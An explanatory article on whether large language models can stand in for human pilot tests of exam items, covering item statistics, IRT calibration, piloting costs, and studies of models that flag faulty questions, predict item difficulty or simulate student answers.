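# Using large language models to pilot test questions before students sit them

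## What a pilot with human students shows about a test item

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer most school exam questions, and some researchers propose using them to try out new questions before students see them. A model would either predict how hard a question is or answer it repeatedly in the role of many students. Its results would replace part of the pilot, or field test, in which test developers give new questions to people like the intended test takers before the answers count towards anyone's score.

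Testing specialists call a single question or task an item. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, describe developing a high-stakes test as a long and expensive process in which experts usually write and review the items and developers then pilot them repeatedly with hundreds or thousands of people. Maeda (2025), in *Field-Testing Multiple-Choice Questions With AI Examinees*, hopes that simulated test takers could shorten this process, cut its cost and keep new items from people who might leak them. Some testing programmes hide unscored new items inside live exams and others run a separate trial, so simulated test takers could also spare candidates some bad questions. Maeda's own method was less accurate than human data.

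### What test developers look for

An item may have the wrong option marked as correct, or wording that able students read in a way the writer did not foresee. Reviewers catch many of these mistakes, and a pilot can reveal others because students who do well on the rest of the test get the item wrong more often than weaker students do. In Penn State's guidance for instructors, this pattern is a reason to revise the item, since the wording may be ambiguous or the answer key wrong.

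Developers mostly use pilots to find out how hard each item is, whether it separates stronger from weaker students, and which wrong options (distractors) students choose. The Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study (TIMSS), which tests fourth- and eighth-grade students around the world every four years, does this on a large scale. *Developing the TIMSS Mathematics and Science Achievement Instruments* (Aldrich, Bookbinder and Khorramdel, 2024) describes the field test for the 2023 round. About 120 people from 50 countries drafted some 1,000 items at a workshop, and nearly 600 new items went to trial with 61,508 students in grade 4 and 51,422 in grade 8. Staff first removed items that were too easy, too hard or poor at separating students. Subject experts then helped choose among the rest so that the final set covered the curriculum, and each country checked its own results for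 signs of bad translation.

The field test also let countries practise collecting and scoring the data, which matters most for items where students write their own answers. Before the field test, classes in Australia, England and New Zealand answered some of these items, and TIMSS staff used the students' answers to refine the scoring guides and train the scorers. Even earlier, researchers studied how 13 students in the Washington, D.C. area handled new interactive tasks, and changed the drafts as a result.

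Timing and instructions also need a trial. The US National Center for Education Statistics's *Statistical Standards*, which govern its own surveys, call for field tests of the administration procedures. For timed tests, they also require developers to document how much speed affects scores. If many students in a pilot never reach the last few items, the test is probably too long for the time allowed.

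### Facility and item-total correlation

Classical test theory is the older of the two common frameworks for analysing these data. It treats a student's observed score as the sum of a true score, which reflects ability, and random error. Developers calculate two main statistics for each item.

Facility is the share of test takers who answer the item correctly. If 120 of 200 students succeed, the facility is 0.60, or 60%. A high facility means an easy item, although many testing reports confusingly label the same number "difficulty". A report should also state how blanks are counted. *Reviewing the TIMSS Achievement Data* (Tyack, Fishbein and colleagues, 2025) leaves omitted and unreached answers out of the percentage. If 200 students receive an item, 40 leave it blank and 96 get it right, the facility is 96 out of 160, or 60%, under the TIMSS rule, but 48% if blanks count as wrong.

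The second statistic is discrimination, which developers usually measure by the item-total correlation, the correlation between students' scores on the item (1 or 0) and their scores on the whole test. TIMSS subtracts the item from the total first, because otherwise the item would correlate partly with itself, which noticeably inflates the result on a short test. A clearly positive value means that students who do well on the rest of the test tend to succeed on this item too. A value near zero means that success on the item is barely related to what the rest of the test measures. TIMSS marks an item for review when the correlation falls below 0.10, whereas Penn State advises instructors to aim above 0.20, so the threshold is a convention. A very easy item will often fall below it even if nothing is wrong with the item, because when nearly everyone succeeds, scores on the item vary too little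 to correlate strongly with anything.

For each answer option, Tyack and colleagues report the percentage of students who chose it and the correlation between choosing it and the total score. A good distractor attracts a fair number of students, mostly weaker ones, so its correlation is negative. TIMSS flags an item for another look if any wrong option has a positive correlation, if the percentage correct is below chance (25% when there are four options) or above 95%, or if fewer than 10% of students fall into any response category.

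Suppose an item writer mistakenly keys B as the answer to a four-option item when the right answer is C. The pilot might show that 15% of students chose B, below the 25% expected from guessing, while 60% chose C, and that choosing C correlated positively with total score. A reviewer who saw these results would quickly find the error, which would otherwise have marked most of the strongest students wrong on that item.

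### Ability, difficulty and the chance of a correct answer

Facility on its own cannot separate a hard item from a weak group of students. Item response theory (IRT), which Livingston (2020), in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, notes that many large testing programmes use, deals with this by placing students and items on one scale. It is a family of models that give the probability of a correct answer from the student's ability and the properties of the item. The simplest is the Rasch model:

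P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the student's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The probability of a correct answer depends only on θ − b. This difference equals the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, so psychometricians call the unit of the scale a logit. Each additional logit of ability multiplies those odds by about 2.7.

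If an item has b = 0, the exponent is zero for a student at θ = 0, so the probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. For a student at θ = 1, it is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%. If every student in one school is at θ = 0 and every student in another is at θ = 1, the item's facility is 50% in the first school and 73% in the second, although b is 0 in both. Facility therefore depends on both the item and the students who take it, so a predicted facility means little unless we know which students it applies to.

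Students can also guess, and some items separate strong from weak students more sharply than others do. The three-parameter model, which Säuberli and colleagues use to compare language models with people, allows for both:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The guessing parameter, c, is the probability that a student succeeds when the item is far too hard for them. The discrimination parameter, a, controls how steeply the probability of success rises with ability. Difficulty, b, is still a point on the ability scale, but it now marks where the probability is halfway between c and 1. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.25, a student at θ = 0 succeeds with probability 0.25 + 0.75 / 2 = 0.625. Setting a = 1 and c = 0 gives the Rasch model.

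The table applies the two formulas to three items of equal difficulty.

| Item (all with b = 0) | Student at θ = −1 | Student at θ = 0 | Student at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasch model | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Three-parameter, a = 1, c = 0.25 | 45% | 62.5% | 80% |
| Three-parameter, a = 2, c = 0.25 | 34% | 62.5% | 91% |

Doubling the discrimination parameter a doesn't change the middle student's chance of answering correctly, but it widens the gap between the outer two students' chances from 35 percentage points to 57. Guessing narrows the gap because it helps the weak student more than the strong one.

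These parameters vary a good deal across real items. Xi and Mazzeo (2023), in *Impact of Per-Item Sample Size on Group-Score Proficiency Estimates*, used about 140,000 student records from the 2017 grade 8 mathematics test of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US government's national survey of what students know. Across the 104 items they fitted with the three-parameter model, a averaged 1.04 and ranged from 0.25 to 2.27. The value of c, which is roughly a very weak student's chance of answering correctly, averaged 0.17 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.49.

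### Calibration, anchor items and linking

Nobody observes θ or b directly. A pilot gives developers a grid with a row for each student, a column for each item, and a 1 for each right answer or a 0 for each wrong one. In calibration, a program estimates the item properties from this grid by searching for the values that best account for the pattern of answers.

The resulting scale has no natural zero, so the zero has to be set by convention. Adding 1 to every student's ability and every item's difficulty changes neither the gaps between them nor the predicted probabilities. In the Rasch estimates for its item reviews, TIMSS sets the average item difficulty within each country to zero, so a value of 0.8 means only that the item was harder than that country's average item. Two pilots with different students and different items therefore produce estimates that are not directly comparable.

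Developers solve this problem with anchor items, whose difficulty they already know from earlier students and which they include alongside the new items. Because the anchors appear in both calibrations, developers can work out how far the new scale has shifted or stretched and convert every new estimate to the old scale, which is called linking. TIMSS keeps part of each test confidential and reuses it four years later for this purpose, and its staff check that the repeated items still behave as they did before. An anchor that has become easier for a reason specific to that item, such as a leak, would distort the conversion for all the new items.

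The choice of pilot students matters even though calibration separates ability from difficulty. Säuberli and colleagues list as an advantage of IRT that item properties do not depend on the sample of test takers, but this holds only as far as the model fits. According to *The Effects of Mixture Distribution of Calibration Sample on the Accuracy* (2014), Rasch difficulties tend to be biased when the sample mixes several populations and abilities do not follow a normal distribution. What students have recently studied also matters. If the pilot students have just spent a month on fractions and the intended students have not, the fraction items will look too easy compared with the rest of the test, and shifting the whole scale will not correct that.

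In international tests, some items regularly turn out to be unusually hard or easy in one country. Tyack and colleagues flag an item when its Rasch difficulty in a country differs from the international average by more than 2 logits. A 2-logit difference turns a 50% chance of success into 12% if the item is harder, or 88% if it is easier. The cause may be a flaw in that country's version of the item. The same thing can happen between groups within a country, where specialists call it differential item functioning.

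NCES asks for pilot subjects who resemble the intended participants. The joint standards of the American testing profession also call for tryout samples "as representative as possible" of the intended population, in the 1999 edition quoted by the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2003). Cambridge English, an exam board for learners of English, says in *What is pretesting?* that it tries its items on students with a variety of first languages who expect to take the live exam within a few months. The students get their results back, which gives them some reason to make an effort. Effort matters in any trial held separately from the live exam, because a student who does not care about the outcome makes every item look harder than it is.

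### How many students, how much money, how long

The number of students a pilot needs depends on what the developer wants to estimate. BYU's *Item Statistics and Analysis*, a teaching text, gives 100 to 200 respondents as the often-cited minimum for classical statistics. Cambridge English uses at least 100 students for each pretest, and TIMSS plans for at least 200 answers to each item in each country. The three-parameter model needs far more data, partly because only the weakest students' answers reveal much about guessing. Xi and Mazzeo report a common guideline of 1,000 students per item for stable estimates, and a NAEP guideline of 2,000 for its national-only assessments. Both figures are for final calibration, so quoting them as the size of an ordinary pilot would be misleading.

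With a random sample of n students, the standard error of a facility p is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For an item that half of students get right, that is 5 percentage points with 100 students, 3.5 with 200 and 1.6 with 1,000. A pilot with 100 students therefore estimates the facility to within about 10 points either way. At the same sample size, the standard error of an item-total correlation near 0.20 is about 0.10, so an item measured at 0.20 could plausibly have a true value close to zero or close to 0.40. A pilot of this size will usually reveal a wrong answer key but won't reliably distinguish a mediocre item from a good one. Pilots that take whole classes are somewhat less precise than these figures, because classmates resemble each other.

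Costs vary even more than sample sizes. The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022) puts the cost of writing and reviewing one selected-response item, where students choose from given options, at $1,000 to $2,500, and the cost of piloting it at $25,000 to $35,000. Roughly half of NAEP's new items fail at the pilot stage, so the programme has to pilot about 600 a year to obtain about 300 usable ones. The panel estimates that administering these pilots costs $21.9 million a year.

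Skipping a pilot would probably save NAEP less than $25,000 per item. The National Academies panel cautions that the unit figures probably include a share of fixed costs, such as planning and equipment, which would remain if NAEP piloted fewer items. The panel also concluded, from the few published figures and its members' own experience, that other programmes typically spend far less than NAEP, between a few hundred dollars and just under $3,000 per item for writing, reviewing and piloting together. A financial case for replacing pilots that is based on NAEP's costs will therefore not apply to most tests.

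The time a pilot takes may matter as much as the money. For TIMSS 2023, the writing workshop took place in February 2021, the field test began in March 2022, the organisers settled the final materials by October 2022, and the first students sat the real test in March 2023. Cambridge English commissions questions at least three years before they appear in an exam and sends out around 150,000 pretests a year. Accepted items then stay in a bank for at least two years, so a faster pilot would remove only part of the delay.

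### Why test developers need more pilots than before

Adaptive tests are one source of demand for items. A computer picks each question according to the candidate's answers so far, so two candidates may see almost entirely different items, and the programme needs a large stock of items whose difficulties it already knows. *Some Useful Cost-Benefit Criteria for Evaluating Computer-based Test Delivery Models and Systems* (Luecht, 2005) cites a 1996 estimate that adaptive tests need item pools four to ten times larger than paper tests. At $500 per item, a programme that once needed 200 items a year would go from spending $100,000 a year to between $400,000 and $1 million. The estimate is old, but *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still lists adaptive testing, along with personalised learning and online courses, as a setting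 that depends on constantly refreshed pools.

Items can also become unusable over time, either because candidates have seen them or because their content is out of date. Luecht described candidates who memorised questions and shared them through online networks, after which the programme had to retire those items and pay for new ones. *The Use of Large Language Models to Predict Item Properties* (Smart, 2024) gives overexposure and changing relevance as reasons why existing tests, as well as new ones, need continuing calibration.

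Language models that write test items are the newest source of demand for tryouts. At Kazakhstan's National Testing Center, Abdrasilov, Niyazov and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of Kazakhstan's unified national testing variants using AI*, turned 120 existing mathematics items into 200 new ones, with automatic checks and expert review. When items can be written that quickly, tryouts become the step that limits the pace, and some evidence suggests that AI-written items need them more. In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, 159 medical students sat a test that mixed AI-written and human-written questions. Discrimination was below 0.20 for 56% of the AI-written questions and 26% of the human-written ones, and it was negative for three of the AI-written questions. This was a single exam in one subject, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

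*Prompt engineering for single-best-answer multiple-choice questions in licensing examinations* points out that a distractor can look convincing to an expert and still attract no students. For medical licensing exams, the review describes simulated candidates as a source of preliminary insight but large-scale pretesting as indispensable.

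## Deciding what the model's results will be used for

How accurate a model has to be depends on what the developer will do with its results. If the model only flags questions for an editor to reread, the editor can tolerate many false alarms. But a difficulty estimate used directly to calculate students' scores has to be about as accurate as one from a pilot with real students. The table lists five uses, from least to most risky.

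| Use of the model's results | Evidence needed beforehand | Who bears the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faulty wording or a wrong key | The share of known faults that the model catches and the share of sound items that it flags | Reviewers, who lose time on false alarms |
| Ranking drafts by difficulty | Rank correlation with human results on similar items | Editors, and pilot students who receive an unbalanced set |
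| Dropping drafts before a human pilot | The same error rates, plus a human trial of some rejected drafts | The developer, who pays for replacements, and students if whole topics disappear |
| Supplying starting estimates for calibration | The size of the errors on the difficulty scale | Test takers whose scores rest on items with few human answers |
| Replacing the human pilot | Accuracy close to a pilot's on difficulty, discrimination, distractors and group differences | Students whose scores count |

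Relying on a model's results is riskier when fewer later steps can correct a mistake. A human pilot will expose many of the faults that the model missed. But if the developer drops a draft because of the model's results, that draft never reaches the pilot, and nobody finds out if the model was wrong about it. Without a pilot, the first people to see a faulty item are students whose answers count.

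### Finding faulty wording or a wrong key

Some teachers already use chatbots this way. *How to find the problems in an assessment before pupils sit it* (Anderson, 2026) describes how Matthew Wemyss, a school leader in Bucharest, pastes the task and mark scheme into Microsoft Copilot and asks it to sit the paper as four or five invented pupils, such as one who rushes, one who reads every word literally and one who missed a lesson. On a geography paper for 12- and 13-year-olds, Copilot identified a double negative in the instructions. It also found that the total marks available would be 35, 27 or 33, depending on which two questions pupils chose in one section. The invented pupils don't have to be realistic, because the teacher can check each reported fault against the paper and ignore any that are wrong. The article doesn't report how many faults Copilot missed.

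Wrong answer keys are easier to check for, at least when the models know the subject. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, included a manual check of every multiple-choice question that no model, or only one, had answered correctly. The check came before the main analysis and found two wrong keys, both in a high school exam with 25 such questions. The other questions checked were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question, so a model's failure on a question is only a reason to review it.

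Published error rates for finding faulty questions are less encouraging. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (Moore and Diana, 2026) reviews fourteen studies of automated fault-finding and revision. In one, researchers flagged a clinical pharmacology question when two models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. This caught 6 of the 17 defective questions (35%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 70 sound ones (7%). In a study of dental questions, GPT-4 found 12 of the 44 flaws that two experts had identified. It caught all 7 duplicates, but only 1 of 23 off-topic questions and 1 of 6 wrong or missing answers.

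Models seem to do best on flaws visible in the text itself. *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine* (Aydin, Coşkun and Hamal, 2026) reports near-perfect agreement between experts and two models, Claude and Gemini, on which questions had negative wording. Neither model agreed significantly with the experts on whether the correct answer stood out from the other options. To judge that, a reviewer has to imagine how the options look to a candidate who doesn't know the answer.

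*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gave models more help in checking each question against 19 item-writing rules. Each rule had its own prompt, with a definition, three flawed examples and three sound ones. Moore and Diana report that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an F1 score of 0.39 on educational questions. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of flaws that the model finds, and a perfect detector scores 1. A model that found 39% of the flaws, and was right in 39% of its flags, would score 0.39.

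A high accuracy figure can hide results like these. One toolkit in the review agreed with human experts on 94% of 5,149 judgements about whether a question had a particular flaw. The experts had marked a flaw in only 356 of those judgements, so a program that never flagged anything would have agreed with them on 93%.

A method can also flag too many questions. Lombardi, Destere and colleagues (2026), in *Ambiguity Detection in Medical Exams via Large Language Models*, gave 264 questions from French medical exams to four models and marked a question as ambiguous if at least two models got it wrong in different ways. At least 171 questions (65%) met this criterion. Some may have been hard for the models rather than ambiguous, and an editor who has to reread about two-thirds of an exam saves little work.

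GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models may well catch more faults. A testing body can check this with little effort by running a model on a mix of sound old drafts and ones with known faults. Until it has done so, the main danger is that editors will read unflagged drafts less carefully than before. If the model also repairs the faults it finds, it may change what a question tests. In a trial that Moore and Diana describe, experts judged 17 of 20 automatically revised economics questions free of flaws, but only 14 still tested the intended content.

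### How many flags are correct

The value of a flag depends on how common faults are. Suppose that 30 of 200 drafts are faulty, and that a model flags 80% of the faulty drafts and 20% of the sound ones. It flags 24 faulty drafts and 34 sound ones, so 41% of the flagged drafts are faulty. Of the 142 drafts it passes, 6 are faulty, which is about 4%, compared with 15% of the original set.

This hypothetical model catches far more faults than the pharmacology method did. At the rates from the pharmacology work, a model would flag about 23 of the same 200 drafts, and 11% of the unflagged drafts would be faulty.

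Items that have already passed a careful review contain far fewer faults. *Detection of flawed multiple-choice questions in preclinical medical education* (Srisomsak, Sitticharoon and colleagues, 2025) examined six years of exams at a Bangkok medical school. Of 14,238 items, 81 (0.6%) needed correction after students had sat them, mostly because they had several right answers or the answer key was wrong. The faulty items were spread over a quarter of the exams. If the hypothetical model screened all 14,238 items, editors would read about 45 flagged items for every fault they found.

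| Screen | Drafts or items | Flagged | Faulty share of flagged | Faulty share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical model | 200, of which 30 faulty | 58 | 41% | 4% |
| Pharmacology rates | 200, of which 30 faulty | 23 | 47% | 11% |
| Hypothetical model | 14,238, of which 81 faulty | 2,896 | 2% | 0.1% |

This kind of screen is most useful on rough drafts. It would need a much lower false-alarm rate for use on a reviewed item bank.

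### Ranking drafts by difficulty

Developers who rank draft items by predicted difficulty can spread easy and hard items evenly across pilot forms, or ask writers for more items at a difficulty level where they have too few. The ranking only has to be roughly right, because students' results from the pilot will replace it.

LanguageCert, a language exam board, tested how well GPT-4 could predict the facility of its items. In *Exploring LLM Simulations for Pre-Operational Prediction of Reading Test Item Difficulty*, Coniam, Milanovic and Lampropoulou (2026) used a 30-item multiple-choice reading test that 671 people had already taken. They gave GPT-4 the items without the answer key and asked it to fill a spreadsheet with the answers of simulated test takers at set levels of the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which runs from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most proficient).

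They ran four versions of the trial. In two, they asked the model for 50 sets of answers at each level, from A1 to C2 in one and from A2 to C1 in the other. In the third, they matched the number of sets at each level to the number of people at that level in the real test. In the fourth, they added a syllabus listing the vocabulary, grammar and topics for each level.

With the syllabus, the simulated averages were very close to the real ones. Mean facility was 0.55 in the simulation and 0.57 in the real test, and the average score at each CEFR level was within 2.5 percentage points of the real one. The estimates for individual items were much less accurate. Coniam and colleagues point out that two items were off by more than 0.4, and their item figures show that ten of the 30 were off by more than 0.20. The typical gap was 0.15, slightly larger than the 0.13 that would result from giving every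 item the same facility of 0.55.

The correlation between predicted and real facilities was about 0.45, and much of it seems to come from the order of the items. GPT-4's predicted facilities fell steadily from the start of the test to the end. Its predictions for the first six items were all between 0.83 and 0.86, although the real values ran from 0.38 to 0.86. In the trial without the syllabus that matched the real numbers at each level, every predicted facility was between 0.50 and 0.59, while the real ones ranged from 0.27 to 0.89.

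The average facility is of little help in ranking drafts, even though it is the result that looks best in a summary. LanguageCert's researchers concluded that the method needs substantial refinement before it can inform decisions about individual items. They tried one old model on one short test, and having a chatbot fill in hundreds of rows of answers is a crude way to simulate people, so other methods may do better.

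### Dropping drafts before the pilot

Suppose the developer in the screening example drops all 58 flagged drafts. The pilot then receives 142 drafts, of which 136 are sound. Without the model, the developer could have obtained 136 sound items by writing 160 drafts and piloting them all. Screening therefore means piloting 18 fewer drafts but writing 40 more, which saves money only if piloting an item costs more than about twice as much as writing one. This is easily true at NAEP's unit costs, where piloting costs at least ten times as much as writing. It would also be true where a language model writes the drafts for almost nothing. In most other cases, it makes more sense for an editor to read the flagged drafts and keep the sound ones.

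Dropping drafts for being too hard is riskier. In the LanguageCert data, a rule that removed every item with a predicted facility below 0.35 would have removed six of the 30. Only one of the six was actually that hard, and 79% of the real test takers answered another correctly. The rule would also have kept two of the three items whose actual facility was below 0.35. If such errors fall mostly on one topic or format, the finished test will cover less of the curriculum than its designers intended. A developer can check for this by piloting a random sample of the rejected drafts with students.

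Human trials show that much can go wrong with machine-written items even after they pass a basic check. *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation* describes one such trial in Poland, supported by the International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA), which runs TIMSS. Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write mathematics and science items for fourth-grade students. They removed duplicates and items with obvious errors, such as a missing correct answer, and corrected spelling, but otherwise left the items unedited. They then mixed 96 of them with 96 real TIMSS items. Almost 1,400 students in 36 schools took part in autumn 2024, and the analysis included 1,200 of them. Each student saw a quarter of the items, so about 300 students received each one.

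The researchers found at least one statistical problem in 55 of the 96 machine-written items and 37 of the 95 TIMSS items they analysed. Much of the gap was due to difficulty, with 32 machine-written items far too easy or far too hard, compared with five TIMSS items. Fifteen machine-written items and six TIMSS items had low or negative discrimination. More TIMSS items (23) than machine-written items (16) had at least one distractor that almost nobody chose. TIMSS items are a demanding comparison because they have been through years of editing and field testing.

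Expert judgement did not reliably prevent these problems. The researchers chose a third of the machine-written items from drafts that subject experts had rated highly. In science, these items had fewer problems than the rest, mainly because their difficulty was more suitable. But three of the four machine-written items with negative discrimination also came from this group. Reviewers can often tell that an item is too hard for ten-year-olds, but predicting that stronger students will do worse on it than weaker ones is much harder.

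The American Institutes for Research (AIR), a US research organisation, had a similar experience with personality statements for assessing job applicants, such as "I take charge when the situation needs a solution". These statements have no right answers, and no difficulty in the exam sense. Belwalkar, Curnow and Campbell (2025), in *Comparison of AI and Human-Generated Item Performance*, tried more than 250 statements, about half of them written by ChatGPT, on 686 people. Expert reviewers judged that about 20% of the ChatGPT statements did not relate to the trait they were meant to measure. In the pilot, a much larger share of ChatGPT's statements than of the human-written ones showed differences between demographic groups. Cheban-Gore, Belwalkar and Curnow, in *Using Generative AI for Item Development*, note that statistical flags like these appeared even though the prompts had described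 the intended population and good item-writing practice. They also advise keeping draft items on a secure platform.

Machine-written items do not always perform worse than human-written ones. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025) reports on questions that a model tailored to 71 college courses and that about 1,200 students answered. These questions performed about as well as expert-written questions from an Advanced Placement exam, although different students answered the two sets. Item quality evidently varies with the subject and the method of writing, so it is hard to know in advance which batches could safely skip a pilot.

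### Replacing the pilot

Using the model's predictions as starting estimates for calibration is safer than replacing the pilot, because students' answers can still correct a wrong estimate. To replace the pilot, a developer would need to show that the model's results are about as accurate as a pilot's on everything the pilot was meant to measure, for new items and for the students who will sit the test. LanguageCert's study did not come close to showing this, and the IEA and AIR pilots did not test it, since people answered the items in both. AIR has since begun to study whether model-generated answers can stand in for human data in early validation work, and whether they reproduce biases found in human responses.

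A programme without a pilot may still be able to catch faulty items if it analyses students' answers before it releases scores, as the medical school in Bangkok does. Its staff review any item that fewer than 25% of students answer correctly or that has a negative item-total correlation. These two rules caught 66 of the 77 faulty items for which statistics were available, and staff found the other 11 by looking at which options students had chosen. Both checks would have missed faults that didn't affect students' answers, so the rules' true catch rate is probably lower than 86%. An adaptive test has less of this protection, because the computer uses the difficulty estimates to choose questions while the candidate is still working.

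### Professional standards and the EU AI Act

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, require evidence for each intended use of a test's scores. The 2014 edition, which still appears to be current, does not require a pilot for every test, since developers may review items using data, expert judges or both. Developers who run a pilot should document how they chose the test takers. Those who report item statistics should also describe the sample, which has to be large and diverse enough for the purpose.

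The 2014 edition predates today's language models and has no rule on simulated examinees. Under it, a developer could easily justify using a model to help expert reviewers find faulty wording. The developer would find it much harder to defend 500 simulated examinees from one model as a diverse sample of test takers, and would at least have to disclose relying on them.

European law is less clear. The EU AI Act places extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. In education, Annex III of the Act lists systems that decide on admission, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education a person should receive, or watch for cheating in tests. It does not mention trialling test items. A model that predicts difficulty rates questions rather than students, which suggests that it falls outside the category. But if its predictions went into students' scores without any human data,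 a regulator could argue that it was helping to evaluate learning outcomes.

The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas, such as those that only carry out a preparatory task. Under the conditions reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, a provider who relies on an exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes into use and must also register the system. No exemption applies to a system that profiles people. The European Commission released its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft treats human involvement as irrelevant to the classification. If the final guidelines keep that position, an exam board could not take a system out of the high-risk category just by having an expert approve each predicted difficulty.

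Developers have some time to get advice. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the duties for systems in the Annex III areas now apply from 2 December 2027, according to AiActs' *Instant EU AI Act Compliance Tool*.

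## Getting results from a model that has seen no student answers

A developer can give a language model only the new questions and some instructions. Researchers call this zero-shot use because the model receives no examples of students' answers. It requires no training and works even for a test with no past results.

The four main ways to get results without student answers are to read the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options, pool several models into a simulated class, ask one model to play students at different levels, or describe the skills each simulated student has. In the published trials, researchers often still used some student results to adjust a setting or pick the best models. A developer with entirely new items can therefore expect somewhat weaker results than the best published ones.

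### Reading the probability of each answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token it could write next, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If a prompt contains a four-option question and an instruction to reply only with a letter, a developer can use the scores for A, B, C and D to see how the probability divides among them. The developer then uses the probability of the correct letter to predict the item's facility.

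Säuberli and colleagues tested this on 18 openly available models, using 549 NAEP items in reading, US history and economics and 504 Cambridge reading items for learners of English. The order of the options affects a model's answer, so they gave each model every item four times. They rotated the options so that each appeared once in every position, and averaged the probabilities. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 in position A, 0.80 in B, 0.75 in C and 0.70 in D, the average is 0.80. Four rotations take much less computation than all 24 possible orders, and earlier research had found them about as effective.

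Large models tend to put nearly all the probability on one option, even on items that many students get wrong. The researchers corrected for this with temperature scaling, which divides every score by a number T, the temperature, before converting it:

P(option k) = e^(s_k / T) / (sum of e^(s / T) over the four options)

Here s_k is the model's score for option k. Suppose the four scores are 6, 3, 1 and 0. With T = 1, the first option gets 94% of the probability and the second gets 5%. With T = 3, the four options get 59%, 22%, 11% and 8%, which looks much more like the spread of answers in a real class.

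The best temperature depends on the model and on the students, so Säuberli and his co-authors chose it separately for each model and each group of items, taking the value that brought the model's probabilities closest to the students' choices. They evaluated the models on the same items and therefore describe their results as an upper bound. A developer with new items has no student choices to fit and would have to use a temperature fitted to older items.

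Even with this advantage, the correlations with facility were modest. They were highest on the Cambridge items at level B1 (lower intermediate), where they ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. This means the predictions accounted for about 10% to 31% of the variation in facility on those items. On the NAEP items, most of the statistically significant correlations were in reading and in grade 8 history, and the results varied a good deal between grades.

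The researchers also correlated each model's probabilities with those that NAEP's IRT parameters imply for a student of average ability. In grade 4 history, some of these correlations were significantly negative, meaning that the models tended to give the right answer a higher probability on harder items, possibly because their probabilities depend on what they have read rather than on what students have learned. A question about a famous event may be trivial for a model and hard for nine-year-olds who have not yet studied it.

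Choosing a different model would not have helped much. Neither size nor model family clearly affected the correlations, and the models' probabilities were far more similar to one another than to the students' results. The researchers advise against piloting items this way without training the models further.

Medical exams gave similar figures. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, had 13 open models answer 667 items from the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and 528 from PANCE, the certifying exam for US physician assistants. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, the researchers read the probabilities after the reasoning, at the point where the final letter was due. For the best model on each exam, the probability of the correct answer had a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.33 on the USMLE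 items and 0.39 on the PANCE items. Recording only whether a model was right or wrong gave at most 0.27 on either exam, so the probabilities add information. All these figures are slightly inflated, because each comes from the best of 13 models, chosen on the same items.

This method takes only a few runs per item. It also works with open models on a testing body's own computers, so confidential items don't have to be sent elsewhere. But it produces one set of probabilities per item rather than a grid of individual answers, so a developer cannot use it to calculate an item-total correlation or fit a Rasch model.

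### Pooling several models into a class

One way to obtain a grid is to treat different models as students of different ability. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, tried this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemini Pro and Command R Plus. They put 20 college algebra questions from an open textbook into a single prompt and collected 150 sets of answers from each model. The sets differ because a model chooses its tokens partly at random. One of the researchers marked the answers by hand, and the team estimated Rasch difficulties from them. For comparison, they had answers from US undergraduates recruited online, with at least 99 answers to each question.

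GPT-3.5 on its own ranked the items much as the undergraduates did, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The correlation was 0.78 for GPT-4, only 0.32 for Llama 3, and slightly below zero for Llama 2. But the 150 respondents from any one model were much more alike in ability than the undergraduates, so the researchers also built a mixed class. They took 50 undergraduates, found the simulated respondent most similar to each, and counted how many matches came from each model. Then they drew 100 simulated respondents in the same proportions.

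GPT-3.5 supplied 36% of the matches. The printed share for Llama 2, the weakest model, is 3%, but the six shares add up to 100% only if it is 30%. If the correct figure is 30%, Llama 2 stood in for nearly a third of the undergraduates even though it failed most of the questions.

| Respondents | Rank correlation with all undergraduates | RMSE (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone (150) | 0.87 | 1.90 |
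| Mixed class of models (100) | 0.86 | 1.78 |
| Undergraduates only (50) | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Half undergraduates, half models (100) | 0.93 | 0.71 |

Mixing the models barely changed the ranking or the typical error, and the Pearson correlation fell from 0.83 for GPT-3.5 alone to 0.75 for the mixed class. The proportions also came from real students' answers, which a developer would not have for untested questions.

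Liu and colleagues emphasise how close GPT-3.5 came to 50 undergraduates. It came close in ranking the items, but its RMSE of 1.90 logits was more than three times theirs. That error is almost as large as the 2-logit gap at which TIMSS flags an item as unusually hard or easy in one country, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the difficulties of these items span only about −2 to 2. Part of the error may be a shift of the whole scale, which anchor items could correct. The comparison also favours the undergraduates, because they belonged to the group that set the benchmark.

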